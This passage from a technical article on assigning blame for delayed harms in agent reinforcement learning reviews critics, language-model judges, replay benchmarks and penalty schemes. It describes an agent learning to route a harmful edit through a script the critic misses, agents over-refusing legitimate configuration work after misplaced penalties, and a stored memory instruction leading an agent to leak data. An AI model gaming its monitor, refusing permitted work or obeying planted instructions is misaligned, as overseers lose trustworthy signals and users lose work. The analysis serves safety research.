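Another remedy is to add informative training examples. Gu and colleagues generated new unsafe episodes and paired each with a harmless variant that differed in a single detail, such as a permission or a recipient. In a separate test on 327 pairs of recorded episodes from the same tasks, their method raised the share of pairs in which the guard classified both episodes correctly from 36.4% to 75.5%. Similar pairs with retention periods of 0 and 30 could train a critic to detect the edit.

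Random errors in the scores add little noise compared with the final reward. Suppose each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The penalty for an irrelevant step then has a variance of 0.005, about one-fortieth of the final reward's variance of 0.202. Consistent errors are more serious. For example, if a critic always predicts higher risk when the word "delete" appears, the agent may learn to avoid deleting even temporary files.

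### When the policy changes

The harm probability depends on what the agent is likely to do next, so the critic gradually becomes outdated as the agent is trained. Suppose the agent learns to run the cleanup after an edit only 10% of the time instead of 75%. The edit's true increment falls from 0.469 to 0.063, but an old critic would still penalize it by 0.469, which overstates the risk. If the agent switched to a new script that wasn't in the critic's training data, the critic could understate the risk instead.

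The usual remedy is to retrain the critic on recent episodes and choose carefully which ones to label. Chirra and colleagues request labels only for episodes with enough states unlike any the evaluator has already seen. Their method used about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than other selection methods that had a budget of 2,000. Low and colleagues select the episodes for which TraCeS's cost estimate is most uncertain relative to its size.

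Training can also lower the critic's score without reducing the harm. Suppose the agent sometimes changes the retention period through a script named `restore_defaults`, which the critic scores as routine. A direct edit gets a penalty of 0.469 and the script gets none, so training favours the script even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

Developers can make this harder by giving the critic a list of changed files and settings, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own text. Setting $\lambda$ above 0 also helps, because the earlier step is then judged partly on the actual outcome, however harmless the step looked. Developers can detect the problem by comparing predicted and observed harm. If the critic predicts 40 data losses in 800 recent episodes and the final check finds 225, its scores are too low, and developers should add those episodes to its next round of training.

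## Asking a language model to name the causal step

A general-purpose language model can try to name the causal step without the many labelled episodes that a safety critic needs before it can score steps. The developers can give the model the log of a maintenance episode, tell it that customer records disappeared, and ask which step caused the loss. A model used this way is called a judge, and it answers with a step number and an explanation.

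Asking a language model to name the causal step takes the least compute of any method. The model reads the episode's log, which might have about 9,000 tokens for a 40-step episode, based on the *ReplayRCA* averages of 66 steps and 14,347 tokens per log. Full replay of the same episode takes 16,400 new agent steps. The model can also use general knowledge, so it may flag a retention period of 0 as dangerous after one harmed episode, whereas methods that compare episodes need several.

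### How often judges are right

The best-known test is Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and others introduced in 2025. In each of its 184 failed runs, annotators marked the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. By that standard, the answer in the retention-setting example would be the edit at step 6. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the benchmark's original accuracy at identifying the erroneous step as 25.5% on one of its two parts and 8.8% on the other.

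Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, repeated the test with three newer models and added their own method, DeFA. The table shows how often each judge named exactly the annotated step.

| How the judge reads the log | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| One step at a time | 27.2% | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
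| DeFA | 52.7% | 48.9% | 50.0% |

The first row may understate how accurate a single reading can be. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) also prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro directly on the same benchmark. The model found the right step in 42.1% of the 126 shorter runs and 19.0% of the 58 longer ones, or about 35% overall. Because the same model scored 14.7% on the same runs in one paper and about 35% in the other, the prompt and log format probably matter a great deal.

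Accuracy also falls as runs get longer. DeFA identified the right step in only 17.2% of the runs with 33 to 130 steps, a range that includes the 40-step maintenance episode. All of these runs failed at a task, and none of the figures measures how well a judge traces damage to the step that caused it.

### Following an error through the log

Before looking for the causal step, DeFA builds a dependency graph, in which an edge means that a later step used something from an earlier one. Some edges follow from the format of the log, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A language model adds others by reading the log's content, for example when a calculation uses a number retrieved earlier. DeFA splits long logs into segments and gives the model one segment in full with summaries of the rest.

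The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and draws a second graph of how the failure spread. It compares the steps in that graph and picks one. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA chose step 16, because the table at step 12 contained the missing film. When Deng and colleagues kept the same suspicious steps in the second graph but removed the edges between them, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

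In the retention example, the edit affects the cleanup through a file on the server. The command at step 31 may contain only the script's name, not the retention period. The judge can draw the edge if the agent printed the script earlier, or if the script's output shows that it deleted everything older than 0 days. Otherwise the judge has to guess that the script reads the setting. The summary of the early steps could also leave out the edit, since nothing had gone wrong yet.

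TRAJDEBUG addresses a different difficulty, that failed runs contain many mistakes. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and counted 381, or 7.6 per run. Each run had one critical error. Of the rest, the agents later repaired 61.9%, while 31.4% persisted to the end and 6.6% remained but affected nothing.

To report an error, TRAJDEBUG's judge must quote both the mistaken text and the text it contradicts, such as an instruction or a tool result. The method groups errors that contradict the same thing and checks whether the agent later corrected them. It keeps an error as a candidate if the error caused an irreversible change, still shows in the outcome, or took more than half the run to fix. A language model picks the critical step from these candidates.

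If the instructions were to keep records for 30 days, the edit would contradict them and lead to an irreversible loss, so it would be a candidate. If the agent restored the setting at step 20, the error would count as resolved. But if the log contained no text on what the retention period should be, the judge would have nothing to quote and would normally have to drop the edit.

Across seven datasets, TRAJDEBUG named the exact step in 34.1% of runs on average. The same model with a direct prompt did so in 25.7%, and seven models prompted that way ranged from 20.0% to 31.3%. On coding runs of about 120 steps, TRAJDEBUG reached 24.4%. People find these runs hard too, since no two of the three annotators chose the same step in 8% of them.

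### Labelling every step

*TRIAGE* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the judge label every action instead of naming a single causal step. Each label has a fixed value, which is multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ (0.2 or 0.4, depending on the task) and added to the action's GRPO score.

| Label | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Advances the task directly | +1 |
| Useful exploration | Gathers new information | +0.5 |
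| No progress | Harmless but changes nothing | −0.1 |
| Regression | Does damage or repeats known work | −0.5 |

Agents trained this way had higher task success rates than agents trained with GRPO on household tasks, a simulated shop and question answering. Most of the gain came from detecting regressions in successful runs, where GRPO rewards every step.

TRIAGE shows the judge only the five steps on either side of the action, without the outcome. For the edit at step 6, the judge's input would end at step 11, so it would contain no sign of the data loss at step 31. If the maintenance job involved changing settings, the judge might label the edit as decisive progress. In a harmed episode with $\lambda$ = 0.2, the edit would then score −1.732 + 0.2 = −1.532 and a harmless command labelled as no progress would score −1.752, so TRIAGE would penalize the edit less. A version for delayed harm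 would have to show the judge the whole log and the result of the final check.

Xu and colleagues derive when such labels help. Let $c$ be the amount for a label and $\delta$ the difference between an action's true advantage and its GRPO score. The labels change the mean squared error of the scores by

$$\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,\delta)$$

The first term is never negative, so the labels reduce the error only if they agree well enough with the true credit. If the judge's mistakes make the covariance zero or negative, the scores are worse than plain GRPO's.

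### Why naming the last step can score well

High accuracy can also come from a pattern in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that always select the first, middle or last step, regardless of what the log contains. They tested these rules on several collections of failed runs, including some from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer.

| Collection | Best rule | Accuracy |
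|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop, Llama 8B | Last step | 96% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B | Last step | 88% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | Last step | 67% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen 7B | Last step | 15% |
| Who&When, shorter runs | First step | 16% |
| Who&When, longer runs | Last step | 12% |
| Coding tasks | Middle step | 5% |

The 67% to 96% range applies only to the first three rows, although *ReplayRCA* cites it as a finding about existing benchmarks in general. In most of those runs the agent gave up before finishing. No single action had ruined the task, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent stopped. Naagarajan and Streif looked for an action after which the correct sequence of actions no longer led to the right result, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In those 66, always naming the last step did about as well as guessing.

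The convention also distorts the scores of real judges. One model matched 41% of the labels for the smaller Llama's airline runs, but 85% when Naagarajan and Streif told it to name the point where the agent gave up. Much of its apparent error thus came from interpreting the question differently from the convention.

For delayed harms, the last-step rule fails because the action that sets up the damage happens well before the end. In the retention example, it would pick step 40, nine steps after the loss. A rule that always picked the step where the records disappeared would do little better, since it would pick the cleanup rather than the edit. Anyone testing a judge on delayed harms should therefore include both rules as baselines and report how far the judge outperforms the better one.

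### Tests on unsafe runs

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on safety problems that arise without an attacker, such as sending private notes to the wrong contact. Its 430 risky and 166 safe transcripts average 24 steps. A model made most of the risky ones by inserting one to three mistakes into a safe transcript and writing out the consequences. Three annotators checked these synthetic transcripts, and the benchmark includes only those that all three accepted.

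Judges were much better at noticing that something was wrong than at saying where. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older version of a model in *ReplayRCA*, scored 80.3 out of 100 at separating risky from safe transcripts, measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Its score fell to 45.9 when it had to find the risky steps and assign each to one of five categories, and to 36.1 when it had to use twelve finer types. No model reached 37 on the twelve-type task, even though an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct.

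Part of that drop comes from having to name the type of mistake, which isn't necessary for assigning a penalty. The harm in the transcripts also never happened on a real system. The result still matters for training, because a judge that can only identify an episode as unsafe adds nothing to the final check of the customer records.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also covers runs with attackers. The researchers labelled more than 1,300 runs in which an agent did what the user wanted, did something unsafe or refused. Each label identifies one earlier part of the run as the primary cause of that behaviour, and some unsafe runs also have a chain of contributing parts. For example, if an instruction stored in the agent's memory leads it to send private data to an outsider many steps later, the memory would be the primary cause, and the steps that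 collected the data could form the chain.

A developer can't penalize a stored instruction that the agent didn't write, even when the judge correctly names it as the cause. Training can only make the agent less likely to follow the instruction, so the penalty should go on one of the agent's own steps.

The benchmark also concerns why the agent acted, which may differ from why the action did damage. One of its two baseline methods leaves out one part of the log at a time and measures the effect on the agent's behaviour. In the retention example, the agent runs the cleanup with probability 3/4 whether or not it made the edit. Removing the edit from the log would leave that probability unchanged, so this method would assign the edit no credit for the cleanup, even though the edit made the cleanup destructive.

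### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

*ReplayRCA* tests whether a judge's correction works, without using labels. The judge reads a failed run, is told that the run failed but not why, and proposes one replacement action at one step. The benchmark restores the environment to the state just before that step and confirms that every earlier result is identical. It then runs the replacement and lets the original agent finish the task five times. The judge can't send the agent advice, because the benchmark removes or shortens any free text in the replacement.

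Some agents would succeed on a second attempt without help. Each score therefore subtracts a paired placebo, in which the agent's original action is executed again at the same step, also with five continuations:

$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the original action at step $t$, $a'$ is the replacement, and $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ completes the task and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the placebo keeps a judge from getting credit for continuations that succeed without any replacement. When the benchmark chose steps at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

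The tasks come from a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents refund late deliveries, carry out product recalls and record damaged stock. The benchmark includes a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three new attempts at the task and at most one of five replays succeeded. This left 62 systematic failures. The final check covers refunds, cancellations, stock levels and emails, so the score measures task success. Some failures, such as a wrong refund, would also cost a real shop money.

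Of the 13 models tested as judges, Grok 4.7 scored highest. Its corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3 points, but reached 47.4 when allowed to reason for longer. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't establish a ranking.

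GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose any step, but only 28.1 under the last-step rule, which required it to choose the last. In a second test, the same model saw each run step by step and could replace one action before it took effect. Its score on the 62 failures fell to 30.6, so it benefited from seeing how the run ended. A judge that assigns penalties after an episode has that advantage too.

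A repair can succeed at a step other than the original cause. *ReplayRCA* gives the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund could fix the run. The table applies the same scoring to a maintenance episode that ended in harm, counting a repair as successful if the records survive.

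| Step | Replacement | Records survive with replacement | Records survive with placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Leave the setting at 30 | 100% | 25% | +75 |
| 31 | Restore the setting to 30 | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| 40 | Any action | 0% | 0% | 0 |

As in the earlier comparison with corrected actions, the cleanup has a higher repair score than the edit, although the edit has the larger risk increment. A judge that chose steps by repair score would put the whole penalty on the cleanup. Repair scores are a good test of whether a judge diagnosed the failure correctly, but they shouldn't be used to set the size of a penalty.

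### Turning self-diagnoses into training credit

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's diagnoses of its own episodes for training. Its method, FAULT, deals separately with where an error occurred and how much it should count.

1. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, diagnoses a set of early episodes. For each error it gives a type, a step and an exact quote from that step.
2. The developers discard diagnoses whose quote doesn't match the step, fix a list of error types and train the agent's own model to write such diagnoses.
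3. During reinforcement learning, the model diagnoses each of its finished episodes, knowing the outcome. The same check applies to its quotes.
4. A regression compares successful and failed episodes of the same task and estimates how strongly each type of error goes with failure. This gives each type a price between 0 and 1, and types that don't go with failure get 0.
5. The prices determine the total penalty for an episode, which FAULT divides among the steps with errors.

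If $n_k$ is the number of errors of type $k$ in an episode of $T$ steps and $w_k$ is their price, the total penalty is

$$P=\lambda\,\min\Big(1,\ \sum_k w_k\,\frac{n_k}{T}\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. A step with errors worth $h_t$ in total receives $P\,h_t/\sum_r h_r$. FAULT subtracts this from the episode's reward at that step and then compares the result with other steps from the same task. It updates the prices as training proceeds. The diagnoses themselves receive no reward or penalty, so the model has no direct incentive to report fewer errors.

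On ALFWorld, the simulated household, agents trained with FAULT succeeded in 91.0% of tasks, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO from the same starting model. On question answering, where episodes are short, FAULT scored 43.8% and GiGPO 46.5%. Zhu and colleagues also checked where the penalties fell in failed runs, using a separate language model to mark the decisive step. A run scored 1 if that step got the largest penalty, 1/2 if the second largest, and so on. The average was 0.494 for FAULT, 0.303 for GiGPO and 0.266 for a random order. These scores measure agreement with another model's reading of the log, which is weaker evidence than replay. Both tests also concern task success.

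FAULT could help with rare harms because it doesn't need the episodes in a group to have different outcomes. If none of the eight maintenance episodes lost records, GRPO would get no training signal from them, but FAULT could still penalize a diagnosed edit by an amount learned from other groups. In ALFWorld, 95% of groups gave FAULT a usable signal, compared with 41% for GRPO.

Dividing by the episode's length can make the penalty too small for delayed harms. In a 40-step episode, a single error with the highest weight is penalized by only $\lambda/40$. With $\lambda$ = 1, the edit in the episode that ended before the cleanup would lose 0.025, but its reward of 0 is 0.25 above the group's average, so training would still encourage it.

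The regression's harm estimates also depend on complete diagnoses. The quote check confirms only that the quoted text is in the log, not that the action caused harm. Suppose the agent often runs an unnecessary disk check after the edit that causes data loss, and the model reports the check but misses the edit. Disk checks would then correlate with data loss, and the regression would overestimate their harm. If the model reported both actions, the regression could separate their effects, given enough episodes.

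### When to check the judge by replay

A judge's wrong explanation can sound as certain as a correct one. In one *ReplayRCA* run, nine of the 13 models chose to rewrite an email at step 43, and their corrections worked in four or five of five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five under the placebo. Asking the same model twice catches only some mistakes. GPT-6 Luna chose the same step in 74% of repeated diagnoses, but a model can choose the wrong step both times.

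How a judge's mistakes are distributed across steps matters more than how many it makes. Suppose a judge names the edit in half of the harmed episodes. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 39 steps, each of those steps gets only 1.3% of the penalties, and training still acts mainly on the edit. If the wrong answers all fall on the disk check, that step gets as many penalties as the edit, and collecting more episodes doesn't help.

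As with hindsight estimates, the developers can catch such errors by replaying only the steps that look suspicious. If the judge lists the edit, the disk check at step 20 and the cleanup, running twenty continuations from before and after each of these steps takes 2,580 agent steps, about a sixth as many as replaying the whole episode. A list is also more likely than a single answer to include the cause. In tests on Who&When, DeFA's final candidates included the annotated step in 83.2% of runs, but it picked that step in only 52.7%.

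Replaying an episode to check the judge's answer is worthwhile when harmed episodes are rare, because each one then has a large influence on training and mistakes have little chance to average out. It also helps when the judge's candidate steps are far apart, or when the suspected link runs through files or services that the log doesn't show. If harm is common and the damage follows directly from one command, the judge's answer is usually enough, and the developers could replay only a sample of the judged episodes to look for consistent errors. If the judge is right 80% of the time, replaying 50 episodes would let them estimate its accuracy to within about 11 percentage points.

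Replay can also show that the judge left the cause off its list. The risk increments of a harmed episode must add up to 1 minus the initial harm probability, which developers can already estimate from the training group. In the retention example, two of eight episodes ended in harm, so the increments should total about 0.75. If the judge named only the cleanup, replay would find an increase of about 0.25 there, using 380 agent steps. Because the harm probability was already about 0.75 just before the cleanup, the developers would know to look for the remaining 0.5 in earlier steps.

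## Applying the penalty and testing the result

In the retention-setting example, tracing the data loss gives the developers the risk increments in a harmed episode, 0.469 for the edit at step 6 and 0.25 for the cleanup at step 31. They still have to use these increments to update the model's weights, then check that the trained agent causes less harm and still does its job.

### Four ways to insert the blame

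The blame can enter the update as a per-step reward, a separate safety-only advantage, a mask that excludes some steps, or a weight on each step's loss. The choice matters most in the episode where the agent made the edit but stopped before the cleanup.

| How the blame enters | Edit, harmed episode | Edit, episode without loss | Harmless command at step 3, harmed episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | −0.719 | +0.281 | −0.719 |
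| Separate safety advantage | −0.469 | −0.469 | 0 |
| GRPO score, all steps masked except 6 and 31 | −1.732 | +0.577 | 0 |
| GRPO score, weighted by the size of the increment | −0.812 | +0.271 | 0 |

Step rewards also affect earlier actions because training normally credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. The command at step 3 therefore gets the penalties for both the edit and the cleanup. These errors cancel over many episodes, and a critic can remove much of the noise. Extra penalties sometimes do harm, though. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on tool use, cites an earlier method, ToRL, whose performance fell when training also penalized code execution errors. Agents can also exploit a learned step reward, and Zhu and colleagues note that training too long against one can lower an agent's true success rate.

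Masks and weights determine how strongly the episode's score affects each step, but they can't change the score's sign. In the episode without loss, the score is positive, so both methods make the edit more likely. Only the separate safety advantage penalizes the edit in all three episodes that contain it.

The method in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Meng, 2026) estimates whether each step contributed to verified success and uses that estimate in a constrained policy gradient. The same structure could include a penalty for harm.

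### Setting the strength of the safety advantage

With a separate safety advantage, each step receives

$$A_t=\hat A^{\text{task}}-\eta\,\Delta_t$$

where $\hat A^{\text{task}}$ is the GRPO score for the task reward and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The developers can fix $\eta$ by hand, but *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, objects that the result then depends heavily on their choice. The alternative is to set a harm budget $d$, such as data loss in 1% of episodes, and adjust $\eta$ after every batch:

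$$\eta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \eta+\alpha(\hat c-d)\big)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the measured harm rate and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. The penalty grows while the harm rate is above the budget and shrinks while it is below.

GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty weight $\eta$. In the retention example, multiplying the penalty by $\eta$ scales the standard deviation and the harmed episodes' distance from the mean by the same factor, so a harmed episode scores −1.732 whether $\eta$ is 1 or 100. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and Rowe, 2026) avoids this problem by standardizing the task reward and the penalty separately and then applying $\eta$. Agents trained this way kept to the constraints better and did the tasks at least as well in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

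The harm check also has to be accurate. If it wrongly flags 3% of safe episodes and the budget is 1%, $\eta$ keeps rising after the agent has stopped losing records. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) corrects both the biased measurement and the cancelled multiplier. On prompts not used in training, harmful responses fell from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%. These were single responses from models that read images and text, so the test didn't cover delayed harms.

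### Keeping part of the penalty uniform

Uniform spreading gives the edit 1/40, or 2.5%, of a harmed episode's total penalty. Risk increments give it 0.469/0.719, or 65%. The developers can also mix the two, with a weight $w$ on the increments:

$$\text{share}_t=w\,\frac{\Delta_t}{\sum_k\Delta_k}+\frac{1-w}{T}$$

With $w=0.8$, the edit gets 53% of the penalty, the cleanup gets 28%, and each of the other 38 steps gets 0.5%.

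Keeping a uniform part helps because it doesn't depend on the attributor, the method that locates the blame. If a critic always misses the edit, the uniform part still penalizes it. How much this protects depends on the scale. GRPO gives every step the whole episode score, but in the mixture above, an edit that the attributor missed would get only 0.2/40, or 0.5%, of the correction it would get from the whole score.

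Mixing undivided scores gives much more protection. Each step then receives 0.2 times (the episode's reward minus the average reward), plus 0.8 times its own negative increment. In a harmed episode, the edit gets −0.519, the cleanup −0.344 and every other step −0.144. If the attributor misses the edit, the correction there and the noise at irrelevant steps are both 20% of what they would be under uniform spreading. The developers therefore need about as many episodes as with uniform spreading, but the agent learns more slowly at the same learning rate.

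The uniform part adds noise that exact increments would avoid. It also doesn't correct consistent false blame, such as a penalty that always falls on a harmless disk check.

A fixed weight treats every step as equally uncertain. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes ECPO, which adjusts the weight by state and builds on GiGPO's comparison of actions from the same state. In the paper's example, the agent takes one action seven times and succeeds six times, and takes another once and succeeds. GiGPO gives the second action +0.38 and the first an average of −0.05, although the only evidence for the second is one lucky episode. The share of states with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training.

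ECPO makes two corrections. First, it moves each action's average reward towards the average for the state, moving rarely tried actions further. Then it standardizes the results and multiplies them by a gate, which is close to the fraction of the variation in reward that the choice of action explains. In the example, the first correction can lower the lucky action's score only from 1.4 to 1, however strong the correction is, because standardizing stretches the scores again. The gate lowers the score much more, because the choice of action explains only 2% of the variation.

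In the retention example, the choice at step 6 explains 56% of the variation. With a mild first correction, the edit gets an extra −0.65 in all three episodes, which lowers its score in the episode without loss from +0.58 to −0.08. Where the agent always takes the same action, the gate is zero and only the episode's score remains.

ECPO was tested on ALFWorld and WebShop, which measured task success but not harm. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised task success over GiGPO by 5.2 percentage points in ALFWorld and 7.3 in WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.1 and 2.3 points.

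### Where published safety training puts the penalty

Three projects train agents directly on safety. Two give each episode a single score, and the third adds a separate score for each search query.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, which trains an agent to plan, optionally check its plan for risks, and then act or refuse. A language-model judge compares every pair in a group of four episodes. An episode earns 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, and GRPO applies this total, together with terms for format and length, to the whole episode.

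Comparing whole episodes can still catch an edit that did no damage. Suppose the judge compares four maintenance episodes: two without the edit, one with the edit but no data loss, and one with data loss. If it identifies the edit as dangerous, the episodes earn 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 0 points, and GRPO gives every step in the third a score of −0.47, not just the edit. A check of the customer records alone would give that episode a positive score.

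MOSAIC's results depended on the model. On a benchmark of malicious requests, the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.18 to 0.09, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 15%. Phi-4 initially refused too many harmless requests. That rate fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores each episode with a checklist written for the task, covering the choice of tools, their arguments, the final response and helpfulness. Programs check almost all of the criteria, and the weighted average of the scores is the episode's reward for GRPO. A failed criterion often refers to a particular tool call, so developers could penalize that call specifically, but the average doesn't record which call failed.

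For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, and accuracy on a tool-calling test fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The training episodes had at most four turns, far too few to include a delay as long as the 25 steps in the retention example.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to identifying the step at fault. The agent answers questions using up to three searches. An unsafe answer to a dangerous request receives −1.5, and a safe one receives 1 to 4 points for helpfulness. A judge also rates each query, and training adds +1 for a safe query or −3.5 for an unsafe one at the token that closes the query. These query rewards have a weight of only 0.01, so an unsafe first query lowers the reward by 0.035.

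Zhan and colleagues report that their agent gave over 70% fewer harmful answers than one they trained only to answer correctly. The reduction averaged 84% across the three test sets for the 7-billion-parameter model and 62% for the 3-billion one. The table shows what each part of the reward contributed in the larger model.

| Reward | Harmful answers | Used search | Helpfulness of safe answers (1 to 4) |
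|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 52.0% | 68% | 2.6 |
| Full SafeSearch | 8.5% | 12% | 2.7 |
| Without the query term | 14.5% | 34% | 2.5 |
| Without the helpfulness term | 7.4% | 21% | 2.0 |
| Without either term | 4.5% | 6% | 1.9 |

Most of the reduction came from the reward on the final answer. Adding the query term lowered harm further when the reward included helpfulness, but harm was higher with it when the reward left helpfulness out. The agent that almost stopped searching had the lowest harm rate, but it answered 32.3% of one set of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 40.8% for the full method.

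None of the three projects tests a harm that is separated from its cause by many ordinary steps. SafeSearch's judge rates each query's wording, not its effect on the answer, so a similar judge would miss a harmful edit that looks routine.

### What misplaced blame does to the agent

The harm rate can fall even when training has failed in one of two opposite ways. The figures below are made up. Before training, the agent sets the retention period to 0 in 37.5% of episodes and runs the cleanup in 75%. The last column covers separate tasks in which an administrator has asked for a legitimate change, such as raising the period to 90 days.

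| What training penalized | Sets period to 0 | Runs cleanup | Loss from the agent's cleanup | Loss if a nightly job also runs | Completes legitimate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 37.5% | 75% | 28% | 37.5% | 95% |
| The cleanup | 37.5% | 10% | 4% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Every edit | 2% | 75% | 1.5% | 2% | 20% |
| Only the harmful edit | 2% | 75% | 1.5% | 2% | 95% |

Penalizing the cleanup reduces measured losses by almost 90%, but the agent still makes the harmful edit and stops doing routine maintenance. This failure becomes visible when another process runs the cleanup. If every edit is penalized, the records are safe, but the agent refuses ordinary configuration work, which can be detected only in tasks that require a legitimate edit.

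The second failure is easy to cause because a command that sets the period to 0 shares nearly all its tokens with one that sets it to 90, and the penalty acts on every token. Suppose a legitimate change earns 1 point and $\eta$ is 10. If the attributor wrongly assigns an increment of 0.469 to more than 21% of such changes, refusing them earns more on average than making them. This threshold falls as $\eta$ rises.

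In extreme cases, the agent stops using tools. When Loye and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse episodes, its average risk score fell to 6.9%, compared with 28.2% under RUBAS. But its tool-calling accuracy fell from 68.4% to zero.

Uniform penalties can also discourage tool use without any obvious collapse. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies models trained to solve mathematics problems by running code. It proves that the scores on tool-call tokens have a negative sum exactly when incorrect episodes contain more such tokens per turn than correct ones. This can happen even if most episodes are correct.

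The same arithmetic applies to harm. Suppose all eight maintenance episodes have 40 turns, and tool calls average 30 tokens per turn in the two harmed episodes and 24 in the six safe ones. The harmed episodes contribute 2,400 × (−1.732) = −4,157 to the total score for tool-call tokens, and the safe ones contribute 5,760 × 0.577 = +3,326. Tool-call tokens therefore score −0.10 on average, so the update discourages tool calls in general.

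Giving every token the same weight, the remedy described earlier for diluted penalties, makes this problem worse in long episodes. In the mathematics experiments, weighting by length turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. Failed calls add to the problem because the model tends to retry them, and every retry in an incorrect episode gets the same negative score. An agent that noticed the missing records at step 32 and tried to restore them would likewise be penalized for each attempt. If the penalty were based on risk increments instead, futile attempts would not be penalized.

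The paper's remedy is Transition-Aware Credit Assignment, or TACA. When the average score of the tool-call tokens is negative, TACA adds just enough to each token's score to bring the average up to zero. In the maintenance example, it would add 0.10. It also compares the rewards of episodes with and without tools for the same prompt, and trains the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier correct episodes. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion one. Removing any of the three parts from the smaller model's training lowered its average accuracy by about 3 points.

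TACA's adjustment is less clearly right for harm. An agent can destroy records only through its tools, so a negative average for tool calls may be justified. The adjustment also adds the same amount to every call, so the edit and a harmless command still have the same score. But the average is worth monitoring, because a steady decline would let developers detect over-avoidance before the agent begins refusing work.

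### A test with planted causes

To compare methods fairly, the developers need tasks in which they know which step caused the harm. The environment can record the step at which the agent makes a dangerous change, but the task must give the agent a reason to make one. For example, the agent may have to free disk space on a server where the quickest way is to set the retention period to 0. To test attribution separately, the developers can insert this kind of change into recorded episodes, then replay them with and without it to confirm that it caused the harm.

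Each harmful episode needs one label for the step that initiates the harm and another for the step that executes it. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for safety monitors, similarly marks the first visible sign of risk and the point at which continuing would cause irreversible harm in 1,139 episodes. The safe and unsafe cases in *ATBench* diverge only at the later step. A test for delayed blame instead needs versions of an episode that differ at the earlier step and then continue alike.

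The tasks should vary in four ways:

- **Delay.** The damage should follow the edit after 1, 5, 25 or 100 steps, or after the episode has ended. The position of the edit should vary too, so that always naming the first or last step doesn't score well.
- **Harmless versions of the same edit.** The same command could run on a server where 0 means "keep forever", or on test data that the user wants to delete. An attributor that goes by the wording alone will blame these edits too.
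- **Legitimate configuration work.** Some tasks should require a change to the retention period, so that the test can detect refusals.
- **Kind of harm.** Training could use lost records and changed permissions, while the final test uses a disabled certificate renewal that the agent has never been penalized for.

Every method should get the same total compute, including continuations, judge calls and the training of any critic. Checking three candidate steps by replay took 2,580 agent steps in the earlier example, enough for 64 more training episodes under GRPO. The uniform baseline also needs careful tuning. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that the supposed limit on training with only a final reward comes from poor training practice, and that such training can be enough for long tasks.

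Training two more agents for comparison helps to interpret the results. The first is penalized at the recorded cause of the harm. If it does no better than an agent whose penalty is spread evenly over all steps, a more accurate attribution method won't help. The second is penalized at random steps. If it does as well as the agent trained with the method under test, that method's gain came from something other than finding the cause.

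The developers should report four results separately:

1. **Attribution accuracy** compares each step's share of the blame with the risk increments that replay measures. In the retention example, the right answer is 65% for the edit and 35% for the cleanup, so an attributor that puts everything on the edit isn't perfect.
2. **Harm rate** comes from new episodes of the trained agent, with a check after the nightly job has run.
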